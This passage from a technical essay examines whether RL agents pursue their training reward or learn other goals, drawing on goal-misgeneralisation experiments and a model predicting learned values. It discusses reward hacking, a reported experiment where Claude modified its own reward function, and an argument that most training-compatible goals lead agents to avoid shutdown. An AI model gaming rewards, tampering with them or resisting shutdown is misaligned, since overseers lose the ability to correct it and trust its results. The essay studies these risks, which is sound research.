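$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted reward that the agent collected from step $t$ onwards and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. Reward enters only as the multiplier $G_t$. A large return moves the weights a long way towards repeating the action, a return of zero leaves them alone, and a negative return moves them the other way. PPO, the refinement that Brown and Young used for their maze agents, compares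 the return with what the critic expected and limits how far each update can go, but reward plays the same part in it.

So reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Turner originally made the stronger claim that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but withdrew that wording in November 2022 because it is not true of policy-gradient methods in general. The formula suggests that the claim fails because the update moves the weights in whichever direction raises the action's probability, which need not strengthen the computation that produced the action.

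He also suspects that training extends the concepts a network already has more easily than it builds new ones. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can quickly learn to run from large furry animals in general. If this is right, the goal an agent learns depends partly on what it could already recognise, which the reward function does not specify.

### Learning without a concept of reward

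The second premise is that this process neither requires the network to represent reward nor automatically leads it to do so. Turner's example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. Before the first bite, the person thinks that it will be fun to see everyone, that the shop is close, and that it is time to get out a wallet. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and thoughts like these become more likely in similar situations, even though none of them is about reward. If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would have grown stronger too, and enough repetitions might produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner therefore accepts that reward-seekers are possible. He thinks the most direct way to get one is to start with an agent that already makes decisions for the sake of reward.

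He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, and supposes that the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot has no evident reason to want this change, because training has strengthened only its decisions about rubbish. It even has a reason to avoid the button, since it would put away less rubbish if it came to care about pressing it. In a later comment, under the name TurnTrout, he objected on the same grounds to an analogy between AI systems that exploit their rewards and people who work for money. He argued that people wanted money before anyone paid them, whereas the AI does not start out wanting reward and is only updated by it.

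One objection is that an agent might learn early on that putting rubbish away leads to reward, and training would then strengthen this idea. Turner replies that if the room happens to be blue, the agent might equally learn that putting rubbish away leads to seeing a blue wall, so he asks why reward should be singled out. This shifts the burden of proof, but the two cases are not quite alike, because reward accompanies every success while wall colour varies from room to room. Turner partly concedes the point. He writes that in a broad curriculum, with tasks such as mazes and sonnets, every task could reinforce reward-based thinking, while each task-specific habit would be reinforced only by its own task.

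### Selection for whatever accompanies reward

The third premise explains why, even if the first two hold, selecting for agents with high reward need not produce agents that aim at high reward. Suppose that in training an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal square, and that the goal square is the only red object around. Agents that aim at reward, at the goal square or at red things then all collect the same returns $G_t$, so selection for reward favors none of them over the others.

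Training favours a proxy goal and the goal of getting reward equally only when the proxy always accompanies reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) extends the premise to imperfect correlates, arguing that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". Its example is a coding agent whose reward adds the number of tests passed to a score from a separate reward model. Some of the tests contain errors. An agent that aims to pass only the correct tests loses reward on the faulty ones, so training favours it less than an agent that aims to pass every test and score well with the reward model. Goals that correlate imperfectly with reward can still survive, because real training stops well short of the highest possible reward.

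If several goals tie for the best fit, the essay attributes the outcome to "implicit priors", meaning everything other than reward that makes one goal more likely than another. For a language model, these include what it learned in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text. A goal may also be more likely because the network can encode it more simply or act on it with less computation.

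Turner's best-known support for the third premise is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, both directly and through relatives. It produced people who want food, friends and children, and very few who aim at genetic fitness itself. This counterexample refutes the general rule that selecting for X yields an optimiser of X. The rule might still hold for reinforcement learning, and Turner claims only that the selection argument is too weak to establish that it does. A defender of the rule could reply that evolution shapes a genome, which builds a brain that does its own learning, while a policy gradient repeatedly adjusts the policy itself. CoinRun is better evidence than evolution because its agents were trained by this kind of direct adjustment and still learned to pursue something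 that had merely accompanied the reward.

### Why convergence theorems do not settle the matter

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to converge to a policy that is optimal for the reward. If these proofs covered trained networks, the third premise would hardly matter, because the agent would end up maximising reward in every situation, including those where doing so differs from doing the intended task.

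Value iteration is the classic case. It keeps a table with one value estimate per state and repeatedly replaces each entry by the best that any action can achieve according to the current table:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

A large reward in one state raises the value estimates of neighbouring states, then those of their neighbours, until the estimate for every state from which the agent can reach the reward reflects it. Turner points out that if the guarantee applied to people, a person would travel to the far side of the world to take an extremely rewarding drug they had never tried.

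People are not compelled in this way, because the guarantee depends on covering every state. Value iteration does this by updating every state in its table. Algorithms that learn from experience have to try every action in every state many times, and Turner remarks that an AI that did so in the real world would quickly kill itself. Testers can also set the theorems aside, because a CoinRun level with a displaced coin contains states that training never covered, so a proof about the training levels does not extend to it.

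Turner stated in a September 2023 note that the essay addresses only model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent learns what to do without learning a model of its environment to plan with. Algorithms that search explicitly for high-reward plans can pursue reward directly. Turner also wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

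### Which claims the case needs

Turner later counted three claims in the essay, and only one of them is essential to goal-level hypotheses.

An agent's training reward is not, by definition, its goal. If it were, "this agent was rewarded for collecting coins and pursues the end of the level" would be a contradiction, and nobody could test it. The first premise is enough to establish this, because it describes what reward does in training without mentioning the agent's goal.

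Turner's more radical claim is that reward functions, in realistic settings, do not represent goals at all. He thinks designers should treat a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement, not as a statement of how good each outcome is. Reward shaping fits this view well, since designers who reward a mouse for each step towards the cheese do not value the steps themselves. Turner's claim is about what the reward function used in training does express, not what reward functions can express. It therefore does not deny the reward hypothesis, which *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes as the assumption that every goal can be expressed as the maximisation of an expected sum of rewards. That paper notes recent theoretical work suggesting that some goals cannot be expressed this way.

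A goal-level tester can stay neutral on both. Testers often write a learned goal as a reward function so they can compute predictions, which does no harm as long as nobody mistakes that function for the training reward. If no reward function captures a goal, the tester has to describe it another way.

The remaining claim is a forecast that trained systems will not mainly pursue the reward signal. Turner expected that, before an agent could discover reward itself, it would adopt a goal that had accompanied reward, and would then avoid changes that would undermine that goal. He thought intelligent agents would probably also have a weaker, secondary interest in reward. Hypotheses about learned goals would still work if this forecast were wrong, because pursuing the reward signal is itself a learned goal, which the tester can add to the list beside the coin and the end of the level.

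Besides the first claim, the case requires evidence that training on one reward can lead to different goals. CoinRun provides some, and Monster Gridworld, described below, provides more.

### Turner's reassessment

By 2025, language models were exploiting loopholes in their tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He replied that December in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argues that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution that scores well, for example by writing the tests' expected outputs into its program. In reward optimisation, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner says that almost everything observed so far is specification gaming, whereas his 2022 essay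 was about reward optimisation.

As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports the forecast as it applies to tampering, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model chooses ordinary actions because they bring reward. Turner acknowledges that nobody has good experimental data on that, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model's written reasoning does not settle the question either, because a model that writes about getting higher reward may want reward, but it may also be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or repeating phrasing common in texts about AI.

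In the reassessment, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if reward-seeking took hold early in reinforcement learning, when the system would not yet have a concept of reward. People, similarly, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur from the start and training can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

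The second premise, that training need not create a representation of reward, still holds for language models, but it is much less useful for prediction because these models already have such a representation. The other two premises do not depend on what the network knows beforehand, and neither does the claim that reward is not by definition the agent's goal.

One commenter on the reassessment used "get reward" to mean doing things that would make an untampered reward function give a higher value, and saw little practical difference between this and Turner's reward optimization except where an AI can overwrite the number directly. Another replied that the difference would change priorities, because securing the reward function matters more if the model's goal is the function's output. For a tester, the two goals are separate hypotheses about what the model learned, and telling them apart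 takes the kind of choice that Turner's criterion for a reward optimizer describes.

### The goals that training leaves open

Turner's third premise implies that many goals fit the same training, and the training-compatible goal set from the CoinRun example makes this precise. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar define it in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They write a reward function as a list $\theta$ with one number per state, and call the reward used in training $\theta^*$. If $S_{\text{train}}$ is the set of states that the agent visited in training and $\pi(s)$ is the action that the trained agent takes in state $s$, the set is

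$$G_T = \Big\{\theta : \pi(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^*_\theta(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{train}}\Big\},$$

where $Q^*_\theta$ is the value of an action followed by perfect play, as in the Boltzmann formula. Krakovna and Kramar then assume that the agent learns one goal from the set, and that every member is equally likely.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines a related property, ambiguity, that developers can check before training. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training condition. The paper proves that training in an ambiguous environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. Unlike ambiguity, $G_T$ also depends on what a particular agent did in training, so two agents trained on the same reward can have different sets if they behaved differently.

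Krakovna and Kramar use the set $G_T$ to predict behaviour without knowing which goal the agent learned. Suppose an agent reaches a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it has never visited, with no way back to familiar ones. Training did not constrain the rewards of these new states, so swapping the rewards of any two of them turns one member of $G_T$ into another.

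The agent can enter the shutdown state only once, but it can stay in certain other states or keep returning to them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that the agent reaches on its fifth step and never leaves counts as $0.9^4/(1-0.9) \approx 6.6$ visits. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and this other state turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that does not. With $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that do not, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for $n = 9$. The proof also assumes that no reward is negative and that $\gamma$ is high enough for the repeated visits to count as more than one.

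### Whether the learned goal is a uniform draw

The 90% figure assumes that every goal in the set is equally likely, which is a problem even before one looks at any data. Multiplying all the rewards in $\theta$ by a positive number doesn't change which actions are optimal, so the set is unbounded and has no uniform distribution. Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 solves that problem, but the result still depends on how one represents goals, because a uniform distribution over the rewards of individual states differs from one over the weights that a goal gives to features such as "coin" and "wall".

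CoinRun allows a rough empirical test of the draw over states. Training does not constrain the rewards of states in a new level, so under a uniform draw the learned goal would have no systematic connection with coins or walls there. Suppose a level has 20 places where the agent could end up, all equally easy to reach. The learned goal would then rank the end of the level highest with probability 1 in 20, and would do so in ten such levels with probability 1 in $20^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. Yet the actual agents, trained from several seeds, usually ran to the end. The real layouts are messier than this, but no plausible correction would make the assumption fit the results. A tester who expected the agents to pursue something conspicuous that had accompanied reward in training would have predicted their behavior far better.

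Brown and Young found the same kind of structure in their maze agents. Agents trained to reach one object tended to go for other objects that shared features with it, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses attracted the agents most strongly and black least. A uniform draw would not explain this, because it would make the reward of a blue cross independent of whether the agent had trained on a red one.

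The agents trained on two objects in succession still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and they valued the new feature less than they would have without the familiar one present. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably, although order explained only a small part of the overall variation. Agents with the same most recent reward can therefore have different goals because of what they learned before. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training sequence, and they attribute the preference for shape to the type of network they used, so agents with another architecture may well prefer other features.

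Krakovna and Kramar already list the uniform draw among the assumptions they want future work to relax, and Shah and colleagues expect inductive biases to make one of the compatible goals much more likely than the others. The set of compatible goals is still useful as a list of possibilities, but someone has to specify how likely each one is. If they aren't equally likely, the shutdown argument gives no definite percentage, because training might favour either a goal that accepts shutdown or its counterparts.

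Requiring perfect play is a further weakness, because a single mistake in training can exclude a goal that the agent otherwise pursues consistently. A natural fix is to admit every goal under which the agent's training behaviour was nearly optimal, in line with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' analysis of training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best score.

### Monster Gridworld

Shah and colleagues built a small game in which agents trained on the same reward function learn different goals. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gives a reward of 1. Colliding with a monster gives a reward of -1, unless the agent is carrying a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield disappear. Picking up a shield gives no reward. The best strategy is to collect mainly shields while monsters remain and mainly apples once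 the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes had hardly any experience of a world without them. These agents could do well in training whether they valued shields always or only when monsters were around.

Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters some time after step 25. The agents trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and picked up fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random.

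The agents got reward for apples throughout training and never for shields, so they had the information needed to tell the goals apart. They still learned the unintended goal, because an agent pursuing it scored well.

The learned goal was also a matter of degree. One can write the candidate goals as a family of reward functions that give 1 for an apple, −1 for an unprotected collision and $c$ for a shield. At $c = 0$ this is the training reward, and the agent wants shields only for protection. Above $c = 1$ it prefers a shield to an apple even when no monster is left. The short-episode agents fell between the extremes, collecting more apples and fewer shields than a pure shield-collector would. A tester who had listed only the extremes would have found that neither fitted, and it is hard to draw up a good list of candidates for goal-level hypotheses. The published figures are averages over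 eight seeds for each episode length, after the researchers dropped the best and the worst of ten. An average between the extremes could come from eight similar agents or from a mixture of agents closer to each extreme.

A reward-level hypothesis that applies the Boltzmann formula to the training reward wrongly predicts that these agents will ignore shields once the monsters are gone. A tester could instead train fresh agents on the same reward with 25-step episodes. These would also collect useless shields, so the prediction would be right, but it covers only the levels in which the tester runs them. The hypothesis that an agent values shields for their own sake also predicts what the agent will do on a grid that has shields and apples but never had a monster, and it identifies what a developer would need to correct.

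Abdel Sadek and colleagues found similar quantitative evidence in mazes. They scored agents on both the intended goal and the proxy goal in levels where the two conflict, although no agent had been trained on the proxy. When agents earned a low return on the intended goal, they earned a high return on the proxy, so they had kept their skills but were applying them to a different goal. In the keys-and-chests task, the researchers found the proxy hard to write as a reward, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying instead. The mouse could reach at most three chests on those levels, so if it carried more than three keys, it had collected some it could not use.

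### When the training reward is on record

The last argument for goal-level hypotheses needs no theory of how networks learn. Developers who test their own agent usually have the reward function in their files. If the hypotheses are possible training rewards, the list then has one member with a probability of 1, and no test can change that. Expected information gain gives the same verdict. When only one reward $r$ is possible, the average probability of a run over all candidate rewards is just its probability under $r$, so

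$$\log p(\tau \mid r, \xi) - \log p(\tau \mid \xi, D) = 0$$

for every run $\tau$, and every environment $\xi$ has an expected gain of zero. A method that chooses tests by this measure would have no reason to move the coin.

The developers still do not know what the agent learned. If the probabilities from the earlier coin example are assigned to goals instead of rewards, moving the coin provides 0.53 bits of information about the goal and none about the reward. Adding other rewards that agree with the recorded one on every training level does not help, because no test of the network can distinguish between these rewards.

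The argument does not apply when the tester does not know the reward. An outside auditor may receive a trained network with no information about its training, and can reasonably ask what its developers rewarded, if only to check their account. Even developers who have the reward function may not understand it. If the reward comes from a second neural network, or from a set of tests that contains errors, they may need experiments to find out which outputs score highly, though they can run these directly on the reward function, without the agent. Practicing a method on agents with known rewards is also still useful, provided that someone will later use it on agents whose rewards are unknown.

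## A two-level model: each reward gives probabilities to several goals

An auditor who does not know an agent's reward and a developer who has it on file can use the same model. It contains both kinds of hypothesis, on two levels. Training on a reward $R$ leads to one of several learned goals, and the goal that an agent ends up with determines how it is likely to behave. The probability of a behaviour $b$ among agents trained on $R$ is then

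$$p(b \mid R) = \sum_g p(g \mid R, \text{training})\; p(b \mid g).$$

The sum runs over the candidate goals. The first factor is the share of training runs that end in goal $g$, where "training" stands for the levels, the algorithm and the network design. The second factor is the predicted behaviour of an agent that pursues $g$, which a tester can compute by writing $g$ as a reward function and applying the Boltzmann formula. A reward-level hypothesis is a claim about the left-hand side, while a goal-level hypothesis corresponds to one term of the sum. A developer who already knows $R$ can still find out which $g$ a particular agent has.

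### Where the probabilities come from

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) describes an early version of this model, intended for people and animals. An observer watches several demonstrators, each of whom has their own reward function, drawn from a shared distribution, and chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula. The observer infers both the individual rewards and the shared distribution from the demonstrations. A demonstrator's reward corresponds to an agent's learned goal here, and the shared distribution corresponds to $p(g \mid R, \text{training})$. So a tester could train a few dozen agents on $R$ with different seeds and estimate from their behavior which goal each one pursues and how common each goal is.

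A tester without such a collection of agents has to reason from the training process. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this process to Bayesian inference. Training starts from implicit priors and updates them according to how much reward each goal brings. The essay recommends sampling predictions from the resulting posterior, which gives weight to every plausible goal, not only the one that training favoured most.

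The formula has to include the training procedure because the same reward can lead to a different mix of goals when the procedure changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ways of choosing the training levels. The standard method samples levels at random. Regret-based methods favour levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and an agent that pursues a proxy falls short on exactly the levels where the proxy conflicts with the intended goal. Agents trained with regret-based methods were less prone to goal misgeneralization. An agent can keep the proxy goal after training that stops just short of the highest average return, but the paper proves that it cannot do so after training that comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In practice, the regret-based methods did not always get that close.

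The network's design also affects which rule it learns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a network could learn either to count brackets or to check the nesting. All 270 classified new strings of the same kind with at least 99% accuracy. On strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are not nested, one-layer networks never followed the nesting rule. Two- and three-layer networks could follow either rule, depending on the seed and the training settings. Penalising large weights made nesting more common in two-layer networks and counting more common in three-layer ones. These networks learned from labels, not reward, but the labels fit both rules,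 much as CoinRun's reward fit more than one goal.

### A worked example

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 100 agents, each with a different seed, learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent could find the line by tracking either colour. To illustrate the two levels with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of such agents learn to track red and 40% learn to track green. Suppose also that, in mazes with one red line and one green line, the agents that track red go to the red line in 90% of episodes and those that track green do so in 10%.

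Across all the agents, the probability of picking red is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58.$$

To see how much of the variation around this average comes from the goals, let $X$ be 1 if an agent picks red in an episode and 0 if it picks green. The law of total variance splits the variance of $X$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X \mid R) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid g)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid g]\big).$$

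The first part is the variation that remains, on average, once the tester knows the agent's goal. The second is the variation between the averages for the different goals. An outcome that happens with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the total is $0.58 \times 0.42 = 0.2436$. Within each goal the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The part between goals is

$$0.6\,(0.9 - 0.58)^2 + 0.4\,(0.1 - 0.58)^2 = 0.1536,$$

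which is 63% of the total. A tester who treats every departure from 58% as noise is therefore discarding mostly information about goals.

How the variance splits depends on the test as well as on the agents. In the training mazes, both kinds of agent go to the yellow line, so none of the variance lies between goals. Even when the two kinds behave differently, the variance between goals can be very small. If the red-trackers picked red 60% of the time and the green-trackers 55%, the average would again be 58% and the total variance 0.2436, but only 0.0006 of it would lie between goals. A tester who ignored the goals could then predict the agents' choices almost as well as one who used them.

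Averaging over seeds can also hide this kind of structure in measurements of skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied small language models and arithmetic tasks. They found that runs often fell into a successful cluster and a failing one, so they tracked the probability of success separately from how well the successful runs did.

### Several episodes with the same agent

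The figure of 58% is the right prediction for one episode with an agent picked at random. It causes trouble when the tester keeps watching the same agent. Suppose the agent picks red in 9 episodes out of 10. If the episodes are independent given the reward, the probability of this result is

$$10 \times 0.58^9 \times 0.42 \approx 0.03.$$

In the two-level model, the tester calculates the probability of all ten episodes under each goal and only then averages over the goals:

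$$0.6 \times \big(10 \times 0.9^9 \times 0.1\big) + 0.4 \times \big(10 \times 0.1^9 \times 0.9\big) \approx 0.23.$$

Most of these agents track red, and nine red picks out of ten is the most common score for an agent that does. The first calculation makes that score look like a rare accident, which is the same mistake as with the agents that always turned left at a junction.

Both calculations start from the same reward and the same average, but the first treats an agent's episodes as independent given the reward. They are not independent, because the agent takes the same goal into every episode. Each pick is therefore evidence about that goal and about all later picks. By the same calculation as for the displaced coin, one episode provides about 0.51 of the 0.97 bits of information about the goal that the tester initially lacks. One red pick raises the probability that the agent tracks red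 from 60% to 93%, and the probability that it picks red next time from 58% to 84%. Under the independent model, the prediction for the next episode would stay at 58% even after a hundred red picks in a row.

The mistake is averaging over networks before multiplying over episodes, not choosing rewards as the hypotheses. A reward-level tester who trains many networks on $R$ will also get about 23% if they multiply each network's probabilities over all ten episodes and then average over the networks. Averaging first and multiplying afterwards gives 3% again. Kleine Buening and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate runs given the reward, which is correct for their expert, who pursues one reward in every maze, but would be wrong for a trained agent whose goal the reward doesn't determine.

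The number of episodes also changes what the tester is measuring. Over $n$ episodes with one agent, the variance of the proportion of red picks is

$$0.1536 + \frac{0.09}{n}.$$

Running more episodes with the same agent shrinks only the second term. With ten episodes, 94% of the variance lies between goals, so the agent's score mainly measures its goal and is a poor estimate of the 58% average. A hundred episodes with one agent estimate that average with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, while one episode with each of a hundred agents reduces the standard deviation to 5 points.

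Repeated episodes with the same agent can help distinguish rewards that look identical on average. Suppose every agent trained on a rival reward picks red 58% of the time, which matches the average under the first reward. One episode per agent will never separate the two rewards, however many agents the tester tries. But an agent trained on the first reward picks the same colour twice in a row with probability 0.82, compared with 0.51 for an agent trained on the rival. If the rewards are equally probable beforehand, two episodes with one agent give about 0.08 bits of information about which reward trained it, and nine red picks out of ten raise the probability of the first reward from 50% to 88%. In the earlier example of a fork where half of the agents turn left under either reward, a tester planning one visit had no reason to go there, but a tester planning several visits with the same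 agent might.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built this contrast into populations of simulated agents. Each agent had fixed probabilities for five actions, which the researchers drew from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly an agent spreads its choices. With $\alpha = 0.01$ nearly every agent has one action that it almost always takes, and with $\alpha = 3$ the agents mix their actions. Averaged over agents, both populations take each action 20% of the time. After an observer has seen an agent take some action once, the probability that it takes the same action again is

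$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{5\alpha + 1},$$

which is 96% in the first population and 25% in the second.

The researchers did not give this formula to their observer, a neural network that learned to predict agents from their past actions. Its predictions still came close to the Bayesian ones for the population it had trained on, but were worse for agents from other populations. When it trained on both populations together, it learned to expect both kinds of agent. How much to conclude from one observation therefore depends on how agents differ from one another, which the population average does not show.

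### What a goal leaves out

The formula assumes that the training reward affects behaviour only through the goal, and that agents with the same goal behave alike. A tester can check the first assumption by comparing agents that seem to have the same goal but were trained on different rewards. If they act differently in new levels, something other than the goal has carried over from training, perhaps skill.

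The second assumption is at best an approximation. Strictly, an agent's episodes are independent given its policy, provided that its weights stay fixed and no memory carries over between episodes. A goal is a summary of a policy. It is useful because it gives predictions for levels that nobody has run and applies to agents trained on any reward, but it can omit lasting differences between agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues found such a difference among their agents that had no memory and could see only the squares around them. The observer network sorted these agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one exploring the maze clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

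A habit like this persists across episodes, but agents with different habits can still pursue the same goal. A tester who treated an agent's episodes as independent given its goal would repeat the earlier mistake one level down. Adding a level for habits between goals and behaviour fixes this by splitting the variance into three parts: between goals, between agents with the same goal, and between episodes of one agent. Attributing every difference between agents trained on the same reward to their goals would overstate the case for goal-level hypotheses.

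The list of goals can also be incomplete. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues expected one group of networks that counted and another that checked nesting. They found a third group, which judged unfamiliar strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. These networks could not have been using that rule on the training strings, where it gets half of the negative examples wrong. The researchers suspect that the networks picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar data. A two-level model with just the two expected rules would have had to assign these networks to one of those rules.

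A single label may not suit an agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese that was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went to the top right corner. Neither "cheese" nor "corner" describes this agent, but a profile of how strongly it values each might. The $g$ in the formula can be such a profile, and the sum over goals then becomes an average over profiles.

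### Latent policy gradients

In May 2026 Brown and Young published latent policy gradients, a method that predicts such a profile from an agent's training history. It uses the maze agents whose choices between pairs of objects turned out to be orderly. The researchers added 190 agents to the 108 described earlier. The added agents' training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that brought no reward. The researchers tested each of the 298 agents in 276 environments, one for every pair of objects.

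The lower level of the model, which predicts behaviour from values, already worked fairly well, since one score per object had predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. However, those scores come from observing the agent. A developer who wants to know them before running any tests needs the upper level, which predicts values from training.

Two regularities in the data suggested this was possible. The first is that some features are more salient, meaning agents learn to value them more readily. An agent trained to reach a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things, while one trained to reach a red diamond went mainly for red things. Agents trained on black objects generalised by shape. The maze walls are also black, so colour would have been little help in finding the object.

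Values also persist from one training stage to the next and interfere with learning new ones. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, the second stage mostly strengthened its preference for red. The agent came to value crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses.

Brown and Young describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten numbers, one for each of four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for the features that the object has and a 0 for the rest. They describe an agent by ten hidden numbers, $w$. The value that the agent places on the object is

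$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $S$ is a ten-by-ten table called the saliency matrix. Its diagonal entries largely set how fast the agent comes to value each feature, and the other entries allow training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the agent reaches $a$ first with probability

$$\frac{e^{V(a)}}{e^{V(a)} + e^{V(b)} + 1},$$

where the 1 stands for the possibility that it reaches neither.

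The method simulates training with these ten numbers in place of the 4.8 million weights of the real network:

1. Set all ten entries of $w$ to the same starting value.
2. For each stage of the agent's training, take 100 small steps that make the simulated agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. A second stage starts from the $w$ that the first one produced.
3. Use the final $w$ to predict the agent's choices in the test environments.
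4. Compare the predictions with what the real agent did, and adjust $S$ and two other settings to reduce the discrepancy.

All 298 agents share the same 57 parameters: the saliency matrix's 55 entries, which all lie on or above its diagonal, the starting value, and a number $\tau$ that limits how reliably the simulated agent pursues its goal.

For stages without a distractor, one can work out where the simulation is heading. If the stage's goal has features $\phi_g$, step 2 raises

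$$J = \Pi + \tau\, h(\Pi), \qquad \Pi = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-V(\phi_g)}},$$

where $\Pi$ is the probability of reaching the goal and $h(\Pi)$ is its entropy, which rewards the simulated agent for staying somewhat unpredictable. Every step moves $w$ along the same line, in the direction $S^{\top}\phi_g$, and the steps come to a halt when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. A complete stage therefore changes $w$ to

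$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g \rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi_g.$$

The values of $w$ that give the goal a value of exactly $1/\tau$ form a flat surface, and the stage projects $w$ onto the nearest point of that surface. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so a stage ends when the goal's value is about 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent reaches the goal 81% of the time.

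The numerator is the gap between the value that the goal needs and the value it already has, so old values limit how much new ones grow. An agent that has learned to value red already places some value on a red cross, so the gap is smaller and the second stage adds less to the value of crosses. Each stage also leaves most of the agent's other values unchanged, because it stops at the nearest point that satisfies it. The table applies the formula to the fitted saliency matrix, assuming for simplicity that all values start at zero and that every stage finishes.

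| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Given a blue cross and a blue diamond, a simulated agent that reaches one of them picks the cross 73% of the time after the first kind of training, 44% after the second and 61% after the third. The second and third kinds used the same two objects and the same rewards, and differed only in their order. A model based only on the most recent reward would mispredict both agents, since each slightly favours the shape from its first stage.

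The same pattern appears in the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which Brown and Young cite as an inspiration. Once an animal has learned to expect food after a light, it learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the light already predicts the food.

### How well the predictions fit

Brown and Young compared their method with simpler and more complicated alternatives. They scored each by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero when the two match. In one test, they held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. In a harder test, they fitted each model only to agents with one training stage and then predicted the choices of agents with two.

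| Model | Shared parameters | Held-out histories | Two stages from one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Trains on both goals at once, ignoring their order | 57 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Also gives values to pairs of features | 67 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No influence of one feature on another | 12 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Considers only the last goal | 57 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
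| Every outcome equally probable | 0 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The most important result here is that the model that considers only the last goal did poorly. A two-level model whose top level contained only the latest reward would miss much of what can be known about the agent's values, so "training" should include the whole history.

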